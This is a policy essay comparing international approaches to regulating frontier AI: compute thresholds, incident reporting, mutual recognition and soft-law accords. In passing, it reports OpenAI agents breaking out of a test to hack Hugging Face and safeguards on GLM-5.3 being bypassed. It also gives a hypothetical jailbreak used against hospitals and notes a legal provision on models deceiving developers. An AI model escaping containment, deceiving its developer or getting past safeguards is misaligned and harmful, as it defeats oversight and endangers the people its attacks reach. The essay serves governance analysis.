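By Epoch AI's estimates, which CSIS used, only three models were above 10^26 operations of training compute in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. None was the strongest model available at the time. Schwab and colleagues, also relying on outside estimates, put the models of Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada below that threshold.

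In December 2026 Anthropic published figures that cast doubt on the 10^26-operation threshold. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer operations than that, and some of those models had advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high.

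If so, some of the world's most capable models are not "frontier models" under California's law. Anthropic may well count as a frontier developer, because "most" suggests that at least one of its models was over the threshold. But many of the duties attach to individual models. SB 53's incident section, available from Counsel Stack, covers incidents with frontier models. For any other model, a developer is "encouraged, but not required" to report. A serious incident involving a leading, efficiently trained model could therefore fall outside the law's reporting requirement.

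California and New York count a developer's fine-tuning and other later training toward the compute threshold, as well as the original run. If Anthropic's figures leave out any of this training, some of its models may pass the threshold after all. The companies with large frontier models have mostly published safety frameworks that apply to their strongest models regardless of compute, so these frameworks cover some models that fall below the legal threshold.

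The EU's lower threshold probably still covers most of these models, though Kaplan gave only an upper limit, not exact figures. The AI Office can also designate a model below 10^25 on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of business users. California's legislators considered but dropped a weaker version of this power, which would have let the attorney general propose covering smaller developers but required a new law to do so.

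The federal framework avoids the problem by testing what a model can do. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model's hacking ability is high enough for the framework to cover it. This is closer to what a safety regulator cares about than the size of a training run. Anyone can apply a compute threshold if the developer reports the number honestly, but the NSA test is classified, so a foreign regulator can't apply it or check whether a model that fell just short would have been covered in its own country.

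### An illustration with the nuclear regulators' grades

Nobody has agreed on reference levels for frontier AI. To illustrate the method, we can draft two levels and grade four jurisdictions from their legal texts, using the codes that WENRA used for reactors: A for a match in substance, B for a difference that the country can justify on safety grounds, and C for a gap it should close. No panel of foreign regulators has questioned these levels or grades, and WENRA's panels often lowered a country's first grades.

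- Level 1: The developer of a frontier model shall publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces severe risks.
- Level 2: The developer shall report serious incidents involving a frontier model to the authorities within a fixed time of no more than 15 days.

The 15-day limit is the longest deadline in any of the texts, so Level 2 tests whether a text sets a deadline, not how strict that deadline is.

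| Jurisdiction | Level 1: publish a framework | Level 2: report within a fixed time |
|---|---|---|
| EU | C | C for the Act alone, A with the code |
| California | A | A |
| New York | A | A |
| South Korea | C | C |

California matches both levels. Its normal deadline is 15 days, and a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. New York gets the same grades before its law takes effect because WENRA also counts a requirement once a country has published it. Both states' A grades for Level 1 need a qualification, since the developer may black out parts of its framework. In New York, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) lets the developer remove trade secrets and details that could endanger security. The developer must describe what kind of material it cut and why, as far as it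 safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

South Korean developers send the results of their risk management to a ministry and don't have to publish them. They must have a system for responding to incidents, but the Act sets no deadline for reporting them. Both grades are therefore C.

The EU is the hardest to grade. The Act does not require anyone to publish a framework. Under the code, signatories give the full text to the AI Office and publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce risks. The EU could argue for a B on the grounds that giving a regulator the whole document protects the public better than publishing an edited one. Reviewers from other countries might answer that they need to see the framework too. CSIS counts publication as common to all nine frameworks it compared, but WENRA's panels accepted such broad matches early on and later rejected them.

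The EU's grade for Level 2 depends on whether the code counts as formal regulatory guidance, which WENRA's rules accepted, or as a voluntary agreement, which they did not. The Act itself requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline. The code sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. It resembles regulatory guidance because the Commission has formally approved it and uses it to judge the companies that signed. It also resembles a voluntary agreement because companies could refuse to sign it, as Meta did. Two careful panels could therefore give the EU different grades.

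The United States would probably get a C on both levels. The members of international bodies are normally countries, and no federal law requires frontier developers to publish a framework or report incidents. The American delegate could cite only the laws of a few states, and the federal government is trying to override those laws.

The letters also don't show large differences in scope. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, the rules behind California's two As applied to perhaps three models in May 2026, while the EU's rules applied to about eighteen. Nuclear regulators never had this problem because they all agreed on what a power reactor was. AI regulators would need another reference level to define which models the others cover.

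They would also need to agree on what an incident is. Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's computers and copies patient records, but nobody is hurt. Under the EU code, the developer would have five days to report it as a serious cybersecurity breach. In California the developer probably would not have to report it at all, because a critical safety incident there normally involves death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The main exception is a model that, outside tests designed to bring out such behaviour, deceives its own developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. A comparison by Gomez and others, cited by Schwab and colleagues, found that neither system makes developers report near misses or add up related incidents that are each too small to count.

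WENRA graded plants as well as laws, and the plants did much better. Frontier companies might not do better than the laws. Most of the big ones had published a framework before any law required it, so they would do well on Level 1 as written. CSIS cites two outside assessments of substance. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found in 2025 that only three of seven companies reported substantial tests for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks. Another group's tracker of the safety commitments that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul gave Anthropic a B– and other leading developers a C or worse, on an ordinary school scale. Campaigners set both scales, so the exact marks don't mean much, but an A for publishing a document is clearly weak evidence of what is in it.

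Most other countries would start even further back. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules, as of 30 July 2026, of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Sixteen had provisions on at least three of four subjects: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions required model developers to carry out evaluations. A panel that followed WENRA's rules would reject most of the non-binding provisions as strategies or advice. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries from public documents in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, which is based in China. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

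### Clauses that recognise someone else's rules or tests

Mutual recognition requires approvals that other governments can accept, but none of the EU, South Korean or American laws has a regulator approve a frontier model before release. The EU can order a company to withdraw a model, but the company needs no permit to launch it. The American order cannot be used to create a permit requirement. China comes closer, because since 2023 companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the public. But much of that assessment is about content, including political content, so other governments would have little use for the result.

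Article 39 of the EU's AI Act lets a body in a country that has an agreement with the EU do the work of a European conformity assessment body, if it meets the same requirements or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. The EU's 1998 agreement with the United States worked in much the same way. But Article 39 is in the chapter on high-risk systems, such as certain biometric tools. The separate chapter on general-purpose models gives conformity assessment bodies no role, so neither a foreign nor a European laboratory could use Article 39 to certify a frontier model for the EU.

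The EU code is slightly more open to foreign evaluations. When it calls for independent outside evaluators, it does not require them to be European. A company could use a qualified evaluator in London or Washington and include the results in its report to the AI Office. This would be reliance, because the Office would consider the evaluation but reach its own decision.

California has the only explicit equivalence clause in these frontier laws that is already usable on paper, and it covers one duty. The state's emergency services office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting critical safety incidents are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. It works like this:

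1. The office adopts a regulation that designates the federal text.
2. A developer declares that it will follow the federal text instead of the state section.
3. As long as it does, it complies with California's reporting duty, even if the federal reports never go to California.
4. If it breaks the federal standard, it breaks California law.
5. If the federal text becomes weaker, the office must revoke the designation.

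California's designation recognizes a whole set of rules, as the EU's decisions on other countries' data protection do, and it can likewise be withdrawn. The federal text may be only guidance, so once California designates it and a company opts in, the company is legally required to follow what the federal government wrote as advice. The incident practices that NIST and two security agencies published in 2026 might be a candidate for designation if they were strict enough about reporting.

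The clause does not cover the safety framework, the reports on new models or the summaries of internal risks. It also doesn't mention foreign law, so California could not designate the EU code, even though the code's shortest ordinary deadlines are stricter than California's and it covers more kinds of harm. A company with a serious incident in both places has to satisfy each system separately. That may be a small burden for one report, but it's a missed chance to test recognition on a simple matter, where the host regulator would lose nothing by accepting a report written to a tougher standard.

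Regulators also have trouble passing on what they learn. California's officials may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the list does not include foreign governments. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the annual summary will be anonymous. So if a developer told California about an incident that put Australians at risk, Australia would have to hear about it from the federal government or the company. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. He has in mind the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, most of them running an unreleased model, broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.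 His idea would help other American states, but sharing reports with regulators abroad would need a separate legal basis.

Foreign governments that want to rely on American test results also need to know who the testers answer to. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the American testing centre, nominally an independent part of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may not have affected any results, but evaluators of a chemical inspectorate or a security certifier would investigate such an arrangement, and no equivalent evaluation exists for AI.

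### Voluntary commitments

The soft-law route is the most active. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. They later asked the OECD to create the Hiroshima reporting framework, through which organisations report on how they follow the code. According to Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo (2026) in *Inside AI risk management*, organisations published 25 reports in 2025, after the framework launched that February. The OECD released version 2.0 in late May 2026 and received 31 reports between June and September.

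The questions cover seven themes, including risk evaluation, information security and incident management. In the new version, several questions combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see what they mean by it. This makes the answers easier to compare than those in earlier company documents. The OECD also simplified the form to attract smaller firms.

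The rise from 25 reports to 31 is hard to interpret because Version 2.0 is open to organisations throughout the AI industry, and a firm that builds products on somebody else's model counts the same as a frontier developer. The OECD analyses the reports but does not grade them, and nobody visits companies to check what they report. The framework has the self-assessment of a FATF or Basel review but not the assessors. It could still be a useful start, because reviewers need a standard questionnaire and the OECD now has one.

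On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed a separate accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outside auditor check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all three. The signatories will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

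The accord provides for outside audits, which neither California nor New York requires by law. But the companies will choose their auditors and write the standards themselves, so the accord only partly answers Bengio's argument that companies should not "grade their own homework". Its committee has no regulators on it, so its members, unlike the Basel Committee's, can't put its standards into national rules.

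Heads of state and government from nine countries and the chief executives of nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November 2026. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists the countries as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Scott (2026) notes in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. He counted fewer countries and one more company, possibly because the list, which remains open, was still changing.

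Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the American accord and the Paris Declaration, and no Chinese company signed either. The governments in Paris therefore have promises from two of the leading developers but not from the US government, which has the most power over those companies.

The Paris commitments match the earlier routes well. The signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards, and they see a role for the testing network in making results comparable. They agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, set up a public repository and work towards classifying incidents in the same way. If they do this, they will have much of what a country needs before it can accept another's test results.

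Some of the declaration's promises go beyond existing law. Developers commit to being able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. California once considered a shutdown duty, but none of the later state bills that CSIS compared includes one. Governments also recognise a need to clarify who is liable for harm that crosses borders. Other commitments are much weaker. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate", and governments will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

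In the second commitment, the signatories undertake to ensure strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. The words "or recognized" matter most for recognition, because they mean that a country doesn't have to write its own standard. Norway could adopt the EU's, and Sierra Leone could accept one from ISO or the testing network. This is the most realistic option for countries with few experts, and the declaration helps them justify it politically.

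But each authority decides for itself which standards to recognise, and no signatory has to accept another's test results or approvals. The declaration sets no deadline and has no procedure for checking whether two recognised standards are equally strict.

It also assumes that the authorities exist. In Finland, France and the Netherlands, the main authority over frontier models is the European AI Office, an EU body rather than a national one, and the EU did not sign in its own right. Britain's institute cannot oversee compliance, and the business secretary came out against mandatory independent tests less than a month after Britain signed.

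## How the three routes suit a fast-moving field with few developers

Nuclear regulators can spend years on a rule because the reactors will still be running when they finish. AI companies replace their best models within months, so by the time a rule is finished, customers may have moved on from the models it was written for. There are also far fewer frontier AI developers than banks or chemical companies, and nearly all the leading developers answer to one of two governments.

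### How many releases one change takes

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among public models on 3 December 2026. Raschka's figures imply that Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, the date of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The two intervals are 84 and 69 days:

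(84 + 69) ÷ 2 = 76.5 days, or about 2.5 months

The nuclear reference levels that followed Fukushima took 82 months. At a rate of one model every 2.5 months, Anthropic would have released about 33 models in that time.

| Route | Change | From | To | Months | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference levels | Nuclear levels after Fukushima | Accident, March 2011 | January 2018, with 11% still missing | 82 | 33 |
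| Soft law | First Basel accord | US–UK agreement, January 1987 | Deadline for banks, end of 1992 | 72 | 29 |
| Soft law | EU standard on quality management for AI | Commission's request, May 2023 | In effect, October 2026 | 41 | 16 |
| Mutual recognition | Lower limit for Common Criteria certificates | Paris meeting, September 2012 | Revised arrangement, July 2014 | 22 | 9 |
| Soft law | Testing network's guidance on automated tests | San Diego meeting, December 2025 | Publication, July 2026 | 7 | 3 |

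The rows aren't strictly comparable, because one is timed from an accident and another from an official request. The testing network was quickest partly because no country had to adopt its guidance. The Common Criteria row makes recognition look faster than it usually is, because the members were cutting back what they accepted, which is easier than extending recognition. The EU and the United States took from 1998 to 2019 to make recognition work for inspections of medicine factories. In that time, a developer working at Anthropic's pace would make about 100 releases.

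Anthropic also decides what to call a new model. If only every third release mattered for safety, all the figures would fall by two thirds, but the figure for the nuclear regulators would still be 11 releases.

How much this matters depends on what the text says. A level that requires someone other than the developer to test a model before release could stay the same for ten years, but within a year most of Anthropic's new models fell below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Committees can therefore save time by putting duties in the text that is slow to change, and numbers and test methods in one that they revise often. But general duties leave more to each regulator's judgement, which is one reason European countries still license every reactor separately.

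A mutual recognition agreement takes years to negotiate, but once it exists, nobody has to write a new text for each model, and the home regulator's decision takes effect in every participating country at once. Without recognition, if three countries reviewed a model one after another and each took 30 days, the limit in the American voluntary framework, they would need 90 days. Anthropic would have released its next model after 76. The countries could avoid this delay by testing at the same time, if the company gave all three access.

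Reliance lies between the other two routes, and it isn't always quick. After the 737 MAX crashes, the European regulator took ten weeks longer than its American counterpart to clear the aircraft. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 in about ten weeks.

### Where the developers are

American companies make the strongest closed models, meaning those that customers can use only through the developer or its partners. About 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada are well behind the leaders.

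China matters more than its share of computing capacity suggests, because its companies publish the *weights* of their best models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's monitoring or filters.

Raschka measured how far downloadable models trail closed ones by counting the days since a public closed model first scored as high. On 3 December the leading downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The leading model's lag was 64 days when Kimi's developer published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better downloadable model. Companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the lag behind the real frontier is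 longer.

Downloadable models trail the frontier by more in hacking than in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the hacking gap at six to seven months, using Epoch AI's index of hacking ability in October 2026, when the best downloadable model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses the British institute's own tests from a few months earlier and puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The figures conflict on whether the gap is closing, but none is longer than ten months.

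Downloadable models often come with weak protection against misuse. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attacks. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch AI has also shown what the model can do. It gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and the model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser for roughly $1,000 each.

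If the United States and its allies agreed on strict rules and China did not, the rules might delay the spread of a dangerous hacking ability by about half a year. That delay is still useful. Anthropic gave an earlier model to selected defenders before rivals caught up, and Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But defenders also have to install the fixes before the delay ends.

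### A flaw after release in countries A, B and C

Suppose a company in country A releases a model in countries A, B and C, running it only on its own servers. Three weeks later, a researcher finds a phrase that switches off the model's safeguards against hacking, and people start to use the model against hospitals.

If the three countries have written reference levels on testing and incident reporting into law, the company has to report separately to all three regulators. Each can order the company to repair or withdraw the model on its territory. B's staff tested the model before release, so they can check the company's explanation. C's regulator may have nobody who can judge how serious the flaw is, and would probably wait to see what B does. The regulators don't have to tell one another anything unless one of the levels requires it.

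Under mutual recognition, the company reports to A's regulator, which approved the model. B and C hear about the flaw only if the agreement obliges A to notify them. If A withdraws the approval, the model leaves all three markets at once, which is the best result for C under any of the routes. If A thinks the flaw is minor, B can use its emergency powers, but B has never tested the model and most of the evidence is in A. The countries that grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did were in much the same position.

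With only a soft-law standard, nobody has to report anything unless national law requires it. B can still use the standard to run the agreed test and describe the result on a scale that A also uses. C only published a translation of the standard, so its regulator learns about the flaw from the news and has no rule to enforce. The regulator can ask the company for help, and the company may well repair the model for everybody, since it runs one service for all three countries.

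If the company had published the weights, it could take down its download page, or A's regulator could order it to, but withdrawing the approval wouldn't remove the copies already on thousands of computers. B could tell cloud companies on its territory to stop offering the model, and C could warn its hospitals and help them install security updates. None of these steps would require a recognition agreement, and an attacker with a private copy could ignore them.

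A mistake by A before the release is therefore permanent for B and C. This gives them more reason to insist on their own test beforehand for a downloadable model than for one on the company's servers, which the company can still correct. B may depend on goodwill for access to closed models, but once a downloadable model is released, B's experts can test the weights for as long as they like without asking the company or A's government. British and American testers have examined Chinese models this way. CAISI, the American testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable downloadable model for hacking when it came out, though well behind the strongest closed American models.

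### The June 2026 shutdown

In June 2026 a developer's home government acted after a release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company received an export control directive on 12 June that banned all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

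According to Anthropic, the letter contained no details. The company understood that the government had heard of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the method had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that recalling a model over such a narrow finding would halt nearly all releases if the government applied the same standard to everyone. It also said governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process with clear rules.

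Before lifting the ban, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The ban ended on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity.

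Outsiders can't tell whether the shutdown was justified, because the government hasn't published its evidence and Anthropic had a product to defend. But the shutdown does show how much power a home government has, since the United States removed a model from every country within hours. Britain's institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British customers lost access with everyone else, and for several days only American organisations had Mythos back.

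The usual worry about mutual recognition is that the home regulator will be too lenient, but in this case the home government was stricter than host countries might have wanted. An agreement to accept American approvals would not have helped them, because recognition obliges a host to let a product in but doesn't oblige the home country to keep supplying it.

The Decoder reported that the European Commission said such measures must "not be discriminatory". It also reported that some European researchers wanted large joint investment in European models, while others thought Europe couldn't compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treats the episode as another step towards normalising such cut-offs. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that Chinese models reportedly do most of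 what Fable 5 does, so the controls could push foreign customers towards suppliers that Washington can't cut off.

### What a handful of developers changes

Having few developers makes supervision easier. Suppose six companies each released models at Anthropic's pace:

6 × 365 ÷ 76.5 ≈ 29 models a year

A regulator that tested 29 models a year for 30 days each would have two or three under test at any time (29 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 2.4), which a well-staffed institute could manage. The chemical regulators' savings came from avoiding expensive repeat tests for every substance in several regions. Large hosts such as the EU or Britain would save much less by skipping 29 reviews, and they would lose the second opinion. Kenya or Sierra Leone could not carry out 29 reviews a year, so small countries gain the most from using other regulators' work.

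Mutual recognition depends on both sides having something to lose. The United States and the EU each build airliners that the other's airlines want. If the American regulator stopped accepting European findings, the European regulator could stop accepting American findings on Boeing's aircraft. In AI, hosts have few approvals to offer. The EU has a large market, and Britain has an institute whose testing skills developers have found useful. Neither advantage protected access in 2026. European customers lost Fable in June, and the British institute's access to new models came into doubt in September.

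Secrecy makes this dependence worse. The American test of hacking ability is classified, so an ally may learn a result without learning how the testers reached it. Some secrecy is reasonable. But countries accept foreign results on chemicals and computer security because their own experts have visited the foreign authority and looked at its work. For the same method to work for AI, governments would have to let a few cleared foreigners see classified tests.

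With only two likely home governments, hosts also have less protection against a mistaken approval. If France mistakenly approved a car, experts at 27 other national authorities could notice. Few countries outside the United States and China have people who can test a frontier model in depth, and most of those that do rely on voluntary agreements with the companies for early access.

### Proposals for new institutions

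Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. It would work as follows:

1. States agree on minimum standards for regulating frontier AI.
2. The organisation checks whether each country's regulation meets them.
3. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones.
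4. They may also stop exporting specialised chips to uncertified countries.
5. After some time, a country has to have these trade limits in its own law to stay certified.

Governments usually hesitate to punish one another, because each hopes another will take on the burden. Under step 5, a country that doesn't enforce the limits loses its certificate, so countries would have to act together to avoid enforcement. National regulators would still supervise the companies, so the organisation's inspectors would have less need to see developers' secrets. The organisation could also monitor companies directly for a small state that asked, which would help country C.

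Trade limits would be hard to use against the United States, because they work on a country that depends on its trading partners more than they depend on it, and few governments would ban American software. The FATF has never listed the United States for much the same reason. The chip controls are also largely an American tool already. The import ban would be hard to apply as well, since programmers use AI models for many products and a customs officer can't see which model helped write a car's software. Trager and colleagues accept that the scheme has to wait until countries agree on minimum standards, and suggest that a small group could begin. If that group left out both home governments, it would mostly be certifying countries that have no frontier developers.

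Accreditation networks offer a more modest form of recognition. National accreditation bodies already check ordinary laboratories against a common standard and evaluate one another, so that other countries can accept a laboratory's test reports. The same system could cover laboratories that test AI models. It needs no approvals, so it would suit testers without licensing powers, and a laboratory in a country without developers could join. There is already some demand for outside evaluators, but no common list of who qualifies. The EU's code calls for them, Illinois requires one by law, and the accord that six companies signed with President Trump provides for an outside auditor.

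Accreditation shows that a laboratory can carry out a defined method, but testers haven't agreed on a method for the most important question, how long to look for a dangerous ability before concluding that it isn't there. A laboratory that gives up after two days and one that gives up after two weeks could both be accredited. Developers would also pay the laboratories and could shop around for a lenient one, as makers of medical devices could with their certifiers. Accreditation would be more useful for tests with fixed answers and for checking that laboratories keep proper logs, but it would provide little evidence of whether a model is safe.

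OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, proposes that the United States lead other countries in writing technical standards for frontier models. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, these would cover the share of a company's AI research that AI carries out, when people must review that research, and how to classify and report incidents on a common severity scale. The standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and each government would decide whether to put them into law.

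The plan covers *recursive self-improvement*, OpenAI's term for AI systems that do more and more of the work of developing their successors. OpenAI is concerned about this, and approvals before release would miss it because it happens inside a company, perhaps long before any release. A common scale for incidents would also have helped in the A, B and C example, and countries could agree on one without settling who may sell what. Because the standards are not binding, the American government has less reason to resist them.

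OpenAI compares its plan to aviation and financial stability, where countries share standards but keep their own authority. The comparison leaves out enforcement. An airliner can't legally fly without a certificate, and bank supervisors can punish a bank that holds too little capital. AI standards would have that kind of backing only where a government chose to provide it. The plan also builds on a list of institutes that includes Germany's and India's but not the EU's AI Office, which can order a company to withdraw a model from the market. By 30 November, OpenAI was arguing in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It's hard to see how standards that every government is free to ignore could enforce such a limit.

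The developers are also planning a body of their own. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American-led body that would test frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers pay for and run much of their own supervision. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). The body would reportedly be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

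Such a body could be both fast and expert. Hassabis wants the industry to provide most of the body's money so that it can hire the best specialists and pay for large-scale testing, which few governments can match. Its rules would not need parliamentary approval, so it could perhaps revise a test between model releases. Because there are so few frontier developers, three members would already cover much of the frontier.

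The objection to the standards body is about who controls it. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere in Canada, accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety and said the dispute was over who writes the rules. Companies that sell closed models could write tests that are expensive for smaller rivals or that downloadable models cannot pass. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against the body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*), though Meta had its own commercial reasons to oppose it.

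FINRA works under a federal law, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. This government backing lets FINRA discipline a broker who would rather leave. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the AI companies intend to go ahead without government oversight and hope to launch their group by early 2027. Without that backing, an AI company that disliked a result could resign, and the public might never learn why. Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that design choices would decide whether a regulator of this type succeeds. A host country's regulator could use the group's findings as one source of evidence, but it would have little reason to accept the group's approvals, since no government would have checked the group.

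### The United States and China

The American government has favoured voluntary arrangements combined with sudden orders. Trump has dismissed warnings about the dangers of AI as "hoaxes", yet his administration switched off one of the world's most capable models in one evening. Federal officials would find it hard to commit to reference levels, which need a binding rule or formal guidance behind them, and they issue no AI model licences for other countries to recognise. A soft-law committee fits American policy best, but the United States might help write the standards and then delay adopting them, as it has with the latest Basel reforms.

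China's security assessments of AI services are of little use to other countries, and it is absent from most AI groups, but it has a better record on international committees in other fields. It sits on the Basel Committee and applied the 2017 bank reforms a year before the EU. Its aviation authority took part in the international review of the 737 MAX. So it has accepted common standards, and even some foreign scrutiny, in bodies that included it. In AI, it signed the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. But it is not a member of the testing network, and it did not sign the separate Paris Declaration of November 2026.

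The U.S. and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. Curi (2026), in *OpenAI proposes AI standards after U.S., China talks*, reported in September that OpenAI's plan followed discussions between them, and the White House was due to host Xi Jinping that week.

Mutual recognition between them looks unlikely for years. Each would have to let a rival's officials decide which models its own public may use, and the US signals intelligence agency helps run the American tests. Shared test methods for hacking are also difficult, because a good test shows a rival what the testers know about attacks. Trager and colleagues would exclude military AI from their scheme for similar reasons, as they expect arms control to take longer. But hospitals and armies can both use a model that finds software flaws, so civilian and military AI would be hardest to separate for the most dangerous ability.

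Incident reporting is a more promising place to start. The United States and China could agree on what counts as a serious incident, how to rate its severity and whom to call, without comparing tests or approving anything. Both have a reason to want this, because American export controls don't stop people from downloading Chinese models, and an American agent that escapes from a test could as easily end up in a Chinese hospital's network as on an Australian government website. However, governments often fail to cooperate even when they have good reasons to.

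### Comparing the routes

In the combination below, countries put a few general duties into law as reference levels, including a duty to tell other regulators about serious incidents. A committee or the testing network updates the test methods and the severity scale. Host regulators use the home country's evidence but make their own decisions, and can act immediately in an emergency.

| | Speed | Expertise each host needs | Protection if the home regulator is wrong | Inclusion |
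|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference levels with peer review | Slow, though general duties last | High, since each regulator makes its own decisions | Good where the host has experts | Any country with a regulator can join or copy the levels |
| Mutual recognition of approvals | Years to negotiate, then immediate for each model | Low for each model, but hosts must be able to judge the home regulator | Poor, apart from emergency powers | Countries without developers can join but have little to trade |
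| Soft-law committee | Three to 29 releases for one text | Moderate | Some, because hosts can repeat the same test | Few write the standards, many can use them |
| Combination | Fast for methods, slow for duties | Moderate, if small countries share staff | Fairly good | Wide, if the committee admits countries without developers |

The combination does best overall because countries recognise each other's evidence but make their own decisions. It also takes the most effort, since governments would have to pass laws, maintain a committee and train enough people to scrutinise foreign tests. Country C could share a regulator with its neighbours, as the EU's member states largely do for frontier models, or base its decisions on two foreign assessments instead of one. The combination doesn't help if a home government cuts off access or if a downloadable model comes from a country outside the arrangement.

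Some of these judgements are better supported than others. The speeds come from real dates, and two of the rows are about AI. Applying the nuclear and banking figures to AI is an analogy, and may be too pessimistic, because regulators in those fields had to change reactors and banks' balance sheets as well as texts. No government has yet recognised another's AI approval, so there are no dates for that.

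The testing network's joint exercises give more direct evidence on expertise. Some members have no documented run of their own, and even experienced institutes needed one another's help to find a mistake in a simple maths test. More demanding tests would probably need more skill, but nobody has measured how many staff a host regulator would need.

The table's conclusions about mistaken home regulators rest almost entirely on cases involving cars and aircraft. These are fairly close comparisons, because the host countries had relied on work that the home authority had done badly. Regulators could ground the 737 MAX and recall cars, but they can't recall a model's published weights. A model on the developer's own servers is easier to fix than a car or aircraft, because the developer can repair it for every country within hours. The only relevant AI case is the June shutdown, which involved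 a government that may have been too strict.

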